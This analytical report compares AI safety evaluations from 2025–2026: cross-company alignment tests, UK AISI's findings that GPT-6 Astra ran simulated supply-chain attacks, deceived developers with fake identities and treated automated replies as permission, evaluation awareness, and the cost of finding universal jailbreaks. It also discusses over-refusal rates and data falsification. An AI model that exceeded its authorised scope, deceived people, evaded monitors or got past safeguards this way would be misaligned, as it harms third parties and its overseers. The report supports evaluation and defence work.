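Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Opus 4 invented scenarios and played the user in long conversations. Opus 4 also scored the transcripts, usually without seeing which model it was judging. Overall, o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with plainly harmful requests, including for help planning terrorist attacks, when their standing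 instructions encouraged it. All the models showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, though Anthropic considered it less of a problem in o3. In the worst cases, a model came to encourage a user's apparent delusions. This happened with every model but was especially common with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user pushed against them, but scored lower than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreak tests. After reading many transcripts, OpenAI attributed most of the gap on one benchmark to its automated judge, which had marked some polite redirections as failures. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios that tempted models to deceive, 100 times each. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of deception, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models, although OpenAI had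 developed nearly all the scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models.

The two reports give opposite impressions of how often Claude refuses. In Anthropic's scenarios, o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of transcripts and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. On OpenAI's factual questions, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, and o3 refused far less often. Both results can be true because Anthropic counted refusals of mostly legitimate work in high-stakes settings, while OpenAI counted refusals to answer from memory, with web browsing off, where admitting ignorance may be the best response.

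The companies also described the misuse findings differently. Bowman and colleagues reported that models had helped with bombs, drugs and terrorism. OpenAI didn't dispute this, but wrote that the findings broadly matched its existing work on "disallowed content, such as hate speech or illicit advice", and pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had since released. It gave more attention to o3's strong results, which it saw as outside confirmation of its own findings. But o3's advantage depended on which of Anthropic's tests was used. A second automated auditor, which ran 50 investigations of each model using many short conversations, did not find o3 more resistant to misuse than the Claude 4 models.

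Differences in tools affected both sets of results. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only set-up built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI left out "developer messages", a separate channel for an app builder's instructions, because Claude has no equivalent. In a test of whether a maths tutor would withhold answers from a persistent student, adding developer messages raised GPT-4.1's score to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98. Leaving them out made the comparison between companies fairer, but understated how well a customer could make OpenAI's models behave.

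### Two assessments of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". On 28 September, UK AISI published a test in which Astra left its authorised scope more often than Sol.

OpenAI ran a similar test of its own after its agents broke out of a cyber evaluation in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted a second copy of the answer on a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time.

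UK AISI also gave the models difficult cyber challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts. Other language models wrote the responses to its actions, so it couldn't reach any real system. The institute counted supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* reports that, with the cyber classifiers off, Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also deceived the software's simulated developers with fake identities it had created.

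| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a reviewing model has blocked a command | Trying to get round the block | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: workplace software shows a warning or denies access | Looking for another way past it | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: planted service near a hard hacking problem | A substantial attack on the service | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: message board with improper instructions | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
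| OpenAI: 54,218 replayed coding tasks from its own staff | A flag for serious misbehaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| UK AISI: simulated cyber challenge | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Sol's rate ranges from about 0.1% to 64%, depending on the test. In UK AISI's broader study of cheating in cyber evaluations, Sol attempted a forbidden or out-of-scope action in 12.6% of tests, and every other model tried to cheat at least sometimes, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

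Astra did better than Sol on all five of OpenAI's tests in the table but worse on the institute's. The lack of classifiers in the institute's test can't explain the reversal, because OpenAI also ran its planted-service test without production safeguards. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, and this may have affected how Astra treated a planted service but not how it treated strangers' software on the internet. Skill probably matters too, because the institute's headline figure counts completed attacks, and a weaker model that tried just as often would complete fewer. But the institute also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general more often than the older models, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

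OpenAI's evidence supports the claim that Astra behaved better in the situations OpenAI tested. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security vendor Socket, limits the claim in the same way. UK AISI's test contradicts the broader claim that Astra stays within scope, at least unless that claim makes an exception for cases like this one. OpenAI disclosed the problem by including early results from UK AISI in the full system card. The shorter overview, which more people probably read, leaves them out.

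### Stricter instructions

In those early results, Astra's behavior depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. It misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. With only two cases, the true rate under the more explicit instructions could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%, but even 1.4% is far below 12%.

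The 12% and the later 29.2% are both figures for Astra before its release, so the difference probably comes from a change in the scenario or in what the institute counted. For the same reason, it would be wrong to compare the 29.2% directly with the 0.4%. In the results published on 28 September, Astra still occasionally completed an attack after the institute had specified that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Punto Informatico reports that Astra justified some of these attacks by claiming that they were harmless or that nobody had forbidden them.

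Any lack of clarity in the original instructions excuses some kinds of internet use, but hardly deceiving outside developers with fake identities. Astra also wasn't overlooking the question of scope. In a subset of runs likely to produce out-of-scope behaviour, it considered the scope in its written reasoning every time.

Astra often asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. OpenAI puts the share that asked at 81% and the share that went ahead after only automated messages at 27%. The testers chose this reply, and a flat "no" might have prevented many of the attacks, although companies do leave agents running with nobody there to answer.

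UK AISI based the scenario on real events, including its own July 2026 incident. It found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and Sol took 2. OpenAI reports that the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, and that agents had live internet access so they could download tools. The institute had meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks.

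### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness could make either assessment of Astra wrong. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, which would make Astra look safer in OpenAI's results than it is. It may also behave worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real, in which case the institute's results would make Astra look less safe than it is.

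Suppose a model takes the setting for a test in a share $q$ of runs and misbehaves at rate $r_a$ in those runs and $r_u$ in the others. The tester observes

$$r = q\,r_a + (1-q)\,r_u,$$

but wants to know $r_u$, which is the better guide to behaviour in real use. If Astra suspected a simulation in half of the institute's runs, an observed 29.2% would be compatible with any $r_u$ from 0%, if it attacked only when suspicious, to about 58%, if it attacked only when it wasn't. An observed rate of zero is less ambiguous, since $r_u$ must also have been zero in the test unless the model was suspicious every time.

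$q$ is hard to measure. Testers mostly read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and count the runs that mention a test. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found such signs in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, and about 57% fewer after excluding the tasks where either model showed these signs. But OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to reveal misbehaviour there. A model might therefore suspect a test without writing it down.

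Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates of evaluation awareness in six scenarios of its own. Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. On one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra showed this awareness and testing lasted only three days.

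OpenAI recommends treating a test in which the model reasons about how it is being graded much like a test whose questions leaked into the training data. By that standard, OpenAI's 0% result on the planted-service test is weaker evidence than it appears, because both models often reasoned about grading during the test. Astra mostly wondered whether the task was deliberately impossible, which undermines the result less than recognizing the trap would. Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built, but still attacked it more than half the time.

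UK AISI gives a similar warning about its own result. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the institute wrote, the test would be "notably weaker evidence" about real situations. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope. A model that is careful only when it believes its surroundings are real can do damage if it mistakes them for a simulation. The institute's paper on the July incident, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, leaves it uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

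More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment and tried to remove clues about where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

### Results with safeguards off

The 29.2% comes from a scenario designed to tempt the model, with its cyber classifiers off, so it does not estimate how often a customer's agent will attack strangers' software. The institute noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, and OpenAI also monitors customers' agents for misaligned actions. If those safeguards stopped 90% of the attacks, the rate in the same scenario would fall to about 3%, and if they stopped 99%, to about 0.3%. Measuring the share they actually stop would require rerunning the scenario with the safeguards on.

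The result shows what the safeguards have to stop and what might happen if they fail. This matters most where safeguards are weaker, such as inside the company before release. The institute suggested that monitoring and sandboxing (isolating an agent from outside systems) may also be needed, but warned that both could become less reliable as models improve.

The 2025 exchange had the same limitation. Bowman and colleagues cautioned that many of their findings would not apply to ChatGPT, which can have instructions and filters that the API lacks. Products that businesses built on the API would have been closer to the conditions they tested.

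In December 2026, the institute published another result from testing with safeguards off, this time on what models can do when told to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the target systems of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than the institute intended. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. Stricter safeguards make the product harder to misuse but don't change what the model can do without them.

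## Evidence that defences have improved

By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but some systems took hours of expert work, while earlier ones had taken minutes. The simplest explanation is that developers have strengthened their safeguards. Much of the improvement seems to come from a cycle in which an outside tester reports a weakness, the developer fixes it, and someone tests the system again.

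### The repair cycle in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described testing and repair work they had done with the American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the fastest repair. In July, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after more analysis it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but doesn't say whether CAISI tried the attack again afterwards.

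UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. From the start, the institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again, with meetings about once a week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to train its classifiers further, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies. Several concerned the way OpenAI had configured the product, which left some content unchecked. Testing the classifiers alone would have missed those gaps, because that content never reached the classifiers.

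The institute had much more access than a real attacker would. OpenAI gave it internal policy guidance, the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and models with some of their guardrails removed. It also switched off account bans. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the testing, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. On the public product, those flags would probably have led to a ban before the attacker had finished. A count of expert hours doesn't measure this protection, because the testers could carry on after being flagged. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many flags a typical attack set off, and a well-funded attacker might be able to replace a banned account.

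Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers similar work on Constitutional Classifiers. Both institutes tested several versions, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of these and improved its detection systems in response to others. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. The testers had recently found another universal jailbreak with an automated system, and Anthropic was still using it to improve the safeguards when it wrote its account. Anthropic does not report how long the repairs took.

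The companies that made the repairs wrote both accounts, but the institutes supported them. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that the accounts described "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's work. AISI, the British institute, also welcomed them, and it says such work is meant both to strengthen developers' systems and to help governments understand AI's risks. The institutes knew what had happened and could have objected to a false account. Their support makes it likely that the repairs were real, but it can't replace a published re-test of each one.

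### Repairs that nobody outside confirmed

When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in 2026, it developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert red-teaming. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem.

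OpenAI also ran separate campaigns with outside red-teamers and reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak they had found. OpenAI already knew about those jailbreaks and had been working to stop them. Nothing suggests that the updates failed, but the public record does not show whether the system would have fallen within another six hours of UK AISI's attacks or withstood another week of them.

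The institute and OpenAI completed several rounds of testing on the next family of models, GPT-5.6. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they didn't appear to make the model worse at hacking. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

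The times were short partly because OpenAI showed the institute the exact wording of its policies, the monitoring model's reasoning and live feedback from the classifiers. An outsider would probably have needed longer. Even so, each new round of testing showed that experts could still find universal jailbreaks after the previous repairs.

### Why blocking a reported attack is weaker evidence

In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, further repairs to the safeguards reduced a jailbreak's success rate from 10.0% to 0% of tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The jailbreak was the best one found in an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents. It barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

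The last figure is good evidence that OpenAI repaired the weakness behind this attack. It reveals much less about how long an attacker would need to find another. Suppose a system has $n$ weaknesses and a tester finds weakness $i$ at an average rate of $r_i$ per hour. If the searches are independent and the rates stay constant, the average time to the first discovery is

$$T=\frac{1}{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_n}.$$

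If an attacker finds each of 20 weaknesses at a rate of 0.01 per hour, the expected time to find the first one, $T$, is 5 hours. Repairing one weakness raises $T$ only to $1/0.19$, or about 5.3 hours, so the next attacker needs about 16 more minutes on average. The developer can still accurately report that the success rate of the attack that used the repaired weakness fell from 100% to 0%.

Now suppose one weakness is much easier to find than the rest, with a rate of 0.15 per hour compared with 0.005 for each of ten others. $T$ is again 5 hours, but repairing the easy weakness raises it to 20. Retrying the old attack gives a success rate of 0% in both examples, so only a fresh search can distinguish them.

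The second example is also the best argument for the repair cycle. Testers tend to find the easiest weaknesses first, so a developer who repairs what they report removes the ones that most attackers would have found. Repairing a whole class of weaknesses, as Anthropic tried to do in 2025, should help even more. However, a repair may introduce a new weakness, and testers get better at attacking a system they know. Both are further reasons to prefer a fresh search for weaknesses.

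### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's best-known evidence of improvement comes from new searches for weaknesses in the biology safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability. On the second, UK AISI had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which took more than 7 hours, or about 40 times as much expert effort.

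Experts from the same institute attacked both systems. Both times, they targeted biological misuse and continued until they had a universal attack that made the model comply with a high share of harmful requests. The two finished attacks performed about equally well, so a stricter standard for success doesn't explain why the second system took longer to break. That standard could easily have differed if a different team had tested each model.

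UK AISI's figure compares only two systems and names neither. If they came from different developers, the figure partly reflects differences between companies as well as dates. It also measures whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

The testers' skill also changed, which probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, Xander Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" but considers the progress real. He adds that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have improved. If the team that spent 7 hours on the second system was better equipped than the one that spent 10 minutes on the first, the earlier team would have needed more than 7 hours on the second.

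The first attack was fast because it already existed. Once a developer blocks the publicly known attacks, an attacker has to invent a new one, which many people who could copy a jailbreak couldn't do. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. It also argues that even imperfect safeguards on the most capable systems give governments and defenders time to prepare before the same capability becomes cheap and widely available.

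UK AISI's later tests extend the record to cyber safeguards.

| System | Domain | Expert time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the pair | Biology | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, already public |
| Later of the pair | Biology | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, newly developed |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak on all queries supplied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cyber | A few hours, then about two days | Jailbreak for single questions, then some longer tasks; no universal jailbreak at launch |
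| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

The fortyfold increase comes from comparing one pair of systems in one of the best-defended domains, and the times for cyber safeguards in 2026 aren't clearly longer than the time for biology safeguards a year earlier. This doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the domains differ, the testers had different access, and attackers have had another year to improve.

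### Effort rather than capability

Davies has seen no evidence that safeguards improved mainly because models got smarter, though he recalls that people expected this when he started in the field. A more intelligent model could be better at recognising that someone is trying to trick it.

UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan. It found an R² of 0.097, which in a simple linear fit means that differences in capability account for about 10% of the variation in robustness. More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better (a correlation of about 0.31), but the effect is much too weak to explain a fortyfold change. UK AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its defences don't keep up with its capability.

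A weak link with capability doesn't prove that effort is responsible, because the analysis didn't measure effort. A comparison within a single model is better evidence. Davies reports that his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of biology requests, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. The team and the model were the same in both cases, so neither the testers' skill nor the model's intelligence can explain the roughly 30-fold gap. Davies attributes it to the extra work companies had put into protecting against a small set of dangers.

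The subject probably explains some of the gap too. Biological misuse has fewer harmless counterparts than many other kinds of misuse, so a developer can block more of it without annoying ordinary users. The difference between companies is harder to explain this way. The team's attacks on recent models from different providers took about 30 minutes for some models and about 5 hours for others. UK AISI reports a similar comparison in which both models faced biology requests. It says such gaps usually depend on how much a company has invested in building and testing its defences, and on which of its systems it chooses to protect most.

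Developers' own tests also suggest that the gains come mostly from layers outside the model. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult test of severe biology requests, GPT-5.4 responded safely 96.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 95.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.3%. OpenAI describes the last change as a slight regression. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, gave harmless responses to 94.7% of harmful requests without standing instructions, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. With the instructions used on Claude.ai, Anthropic measured 99.5% for both. The newer models were more capable but no better at refusing on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol did improve on cyber requests, scoring 98.1% on examples drawn from real use, up from 92.8% for GPT-5.5, so refusal training can still improve a model's responses.

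UK AISI has seen much less progress in systems whose weights anyone can download. Users can easily remove the model's training to refuse and turn off any classifier around it, so the extra layers of defence that seem to have helped most in other systems offer little protection.

### Four models under the same attacks

FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison removes most of the differences between testers, because one team ran the same attacks on four models under the same conditions. The team broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and used software to recombine them into many different attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a total of several hundred thousand prompts, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

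The cost estimate is the average amount an attacker who already has this software would spend to find one universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, it was $58 for an attack that worked across every domain and $24 for one that worked on cyber requests. Some successful attacks used parts that anyone could find on public forums and code repositories in about 15 minutes.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the lower bound on the cost was $14,000, at least 240 times the cost for Grok 4.5. More failed attempts would have raised that bound even if the models had not changed, so the true gap could be much larger.

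This comparison covers companies at one time, so it can't directly show that any company's safeguards improved, but it supports the claim that deliberate work makes a large difference. FAR.AI attributes the strength of the two best systems to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. It also found that every weakness in the other two was of a known type for which other developers already had working defences. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore give a rough idea of how Fable 5 and Sol would have performed without that investment. FAR.AI wants all developers to meet a minimum standard based on these existing defences.

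The dollar figures are for a low-effort attacker, and an expert could do much better against the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, the experienced red-teamer's attacks were about twelve times as likely to be universal as the randomly assembled ones. If the same increase applied to the $58 estimate, the cost would fall to about $5, not counting the expert's time.

The expert's attacks seem to have been among the 1,500 that Fable 5 and Sol each withstood. But the expert used only the toolkit's parts, without adapting them to each defence, and FAR.AI withheld some attacks.

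UK AISI's experts had no such limits when they found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours. If a specialist charged $200 an hour and needed ten hours, the jailbreak would cost $2,000, far less than FAR.AI's figure of $14,000. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported before launch, and the institute had inside information that an ordinary attacker would lack. FAR.AI's result shows that Sol resists recombinations of common attacks, which is an improvement over systems that don't, but breaking Sol by other methods could cost less than $14,000.

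### When developers loosen a safeguard

Developers also change safeguards to block less. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. Compared with the old classifier, it sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model in Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. To build that classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what it should block, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and basic biology. It still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which could serve either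 medicine or weapons.

Earlier tests of Fable 5's biology safeguards were therefore run on a different system. FAR.AI published its comparison on 29 July, nine days before the announcement, so its null result for biology dates from when Fable 5 blocked nearly everything on the subject. Almost any classifier that diverts nearly every question in a domain will be hard to jailbreak, so some of Fable 5's apparent strength may have come from this broad blocking rather than from an ability to recognise dangerous requests.

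The new classifier may be just as hard to get past. A developer who learns to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones can allow more harmless requests without allowing more harmful ones. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no trigger rate and no results from red-teamers who tried to break the new version. The wide margin may also have stopped some jailbreak attempts that looked like ordinary questions. Only a new search for jailbreaks would show whether they have become easier to find.

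The less capable model that answers blocked biology requests also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to Opus 5 by August. A tester who scores everything the user receives would therefore have to test a different pair of models, even if the classifier had stayed the same.

A developer can always make a system harder to jailbreak by blocking more requests, so evidence of improvement is most convincing when the refusal rate for harmless requests falls or stays level. The biology update meets that condition, but there is no published measurement of whether it made the system harder to jailbreak. Anthropic's next release comes closer to providing evidence on both points.

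### Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, along with Mythos 5.1, a version for vetted users. The underlying model is better at hacking than its predecessor. With safeguards off, it wrote working exploits for old Firefox vulnerabilities in 98.0% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. Anthropic kept Fable 5's biology safeguards but changed the cybersecurity ones.

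Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive work, such as writing secure code and patching known vulnerabilities. It also lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers more often need because they lack the source. In June, Anthropic trained a classifier to stop the technique Amazon's researchers used to get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. If those researchers were working from source code, much of what they obtained would now be allowed. A count of jailbreaks before and after the change would show an improvement that came entirely from the new policy.

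In Anthropic's automated red-teaming, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5. Anthropic had changed the test since June, removing two tasks, adding seven and upgrading one of the graders, so the 5% success rate in the earlier system card isn't a valid baseline. But it ran the new test on both models, so their results are comparable. Fable 5.1 also blocks fewer harmless requests, so matching Fable 5's robustness is an improvement, especially for a more capable model.

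The results from outside testers are also encouraging. Trajectory Labs had earlier jailbroken Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the exploitation of a Firefox vulnerability. It spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, but found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to none of 100 harmful questions and 2 of 100 dual-use ones. It also tried 24 scenarios built around known vulnerabilities and produced no working exploit.

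Whether Trajectory Labs found a failure depends partly on who judges the results. The firm reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that Fable 5.1 had given only answers its policy allows. Four of the sessions ended with a working exploit, but in each case a second, less capable model supplied the crucial parts. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1's help. It doesn't report testing this, which it could have done directly by running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks.

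UK AISI is not among the outside testers that Anthropic lists for these safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. UK AISI had found a first jailbreak in Fable 5's cyber safeguards in only a few hours, so a failed attempt by its testers would have been much stronger evidence than another null result from a contracted firm. The institute can still test the model after release, but customers will already be using it by the time any weakness is found.

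## Selection effects that could produce the same figures

Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, which changed what the public could learn about the model at launch. Developers and testers make many choices like this that determine which results become public. If these choices have become more favourable to developers over time, safeguards could appear to get harder to break without any real improvement.

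A selection effect can create a false trend only if it changes over time. A company that publishes figures only for its best-defended subject will always look too good, but the change from one figure to the next can still be real.

### Keeping the best of several defences

A developer may test several versions of a defence and release the one with the best score. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and each blocks 80% of attacks in the long run. On a test of 64 attacks, each score has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points due to chance. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the released version will score about 87.7%, which is 7.7 points too high.

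An outside tester who repeats the test with 64 new attacks will find that the safeguard blocks 80% of them on average. The reported attack success rate will then rise from about 12% to 20%, even though the developer reported its score accurately and the safeguard has not changed. Readers may wrongly conclude that the developer exaggerated or that the safeguard got worse.

The overstatement is smaller when the versions really differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the test has an error of $\sigma$, the winner's score is too high on average by

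$$c_k\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}},$$

where $c_k$ is the average value of the highest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for ten draws). With $\sigma=5$ and $\tau=10$, the winner's score is only 3.4 points too high, and the winner really is about 14 points better than the average version. Choosing the best version is therefore sensible. The mistake is to publish the score that decided the choice, when a second test on fresh attacks would give an unbiased one.

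When a developer tests several versions of a system and reports the best score, that score tends to be too high, and the excess grows with the number of versions. If the versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the best score is too high by 2.8 points on average with two versions and by 12.5 with a hundred. A developer that compared two versions in 2024 and a hundred in 2026 could report an improvement of almost 10 points entirely by chance.

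An effect of this size could explain many small gaps between system cards and re-tests, but not why the search by Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2% to 96%. It also can't explain UK AISI's times for breaking safeguards, because the institute measured those itself. Testers can make the same mistake in the other direction. If they try ten attacks and report the best score, they make the defence look weaker than it is, unless they measure the winning attack again on new tasks, as CAISI did in its hijacking tests.

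### Which systems and subjects the figures cover

The fortyfold rise in expert effort that UK AISI reported comes from comparing two unnamed systems in biological misuse, one of the best-defended domains. The institute has studied more than 30 systems since November 2023, and 30 systems make 435 possible pairs, so readers can't tell how typical the published pair is.

Differences between companies could account for much of the gap. Among the recent models that Davies's team attacked, some took ten times as long to break as others. If the earlier system came from a company with weak safeguards and the later system from one with strong safeguards, a tenfold difference between the companies would leave only a fourfold increase to attribute to six months of progress. If both came from the same company, differences between companies would explain none of the increase.

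UK AISI acknowledges that safeguards can appear to be improving quickly or hardly at all, depending on which systems and kinds of misuse testers examine, and says its report is not meant to compare particular models. Safeguards can be uneven even within one category of misuse, since some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The result can therefore also depend on which questions a tester chooses.

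The choice of domain can matter just as much. In biology, Grok 4.5 resisted FAR.AI's expert-built attacks better than Grok 4.3 did, but it showed no such improvement in the other four domains. An evaluator who tested only biology would have reported a large improvement that tests of cyber requests alone would not have shown.

The choice of measure has a similar effect. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models from leading companies with both single messages and longer conversations. Combining the two kinds of test ranked the models differently than either kind did alone. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, but their result is a reason for caution about any developer that reports only the measure on which its model does best.

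Testing more systems also tends to raise the longest time needed to break any of them. Suppose safeguards aren't improving, but the time needed to break them varies between systems, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of three. The most resistant of four systems will typically take about 3 times as long to break as an average one, and the most resistant of 30 about 9 times as long. Testing 30 systems instead of four would therefore roughly triple the longest time.

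These effects could make a modest improvement look dramatic, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. In May 2024, basic attacks worked on all four models in UK AISI's first published safeguard tests. By late 2025, some systems took specialists hours to break. Four models is a small sample, but a company with strong safeguards in early 2024 would have had good reason to publicise them.

### Who invites testers, and whom they invite

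UK AISI does much of its safeguard testing in partnership with the companies that built the systems. Companies with strong safeguards have more to gain from these partnerships, because they get useful reports and perhaps a favourable result to publish, while companies that expect to do badly may prefer not to take part. Invited tests would then make the industry's safeguards look stronger than they are.

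FAR.AI's comparison suggests how large this bias could be. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks only in the models from xAI and Google. If it had tested only companies that volunteered, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had volunteered, it would have reported none.

A false trend of improvement would require companies with strong safeguards to make up a growing share of the tests. If companies with weaker safeguards join later, the average could fall even while every company improves. Invited testers also tend to have more access than real attackers, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.6. This makes safeguards look weaker than they would be in practice.

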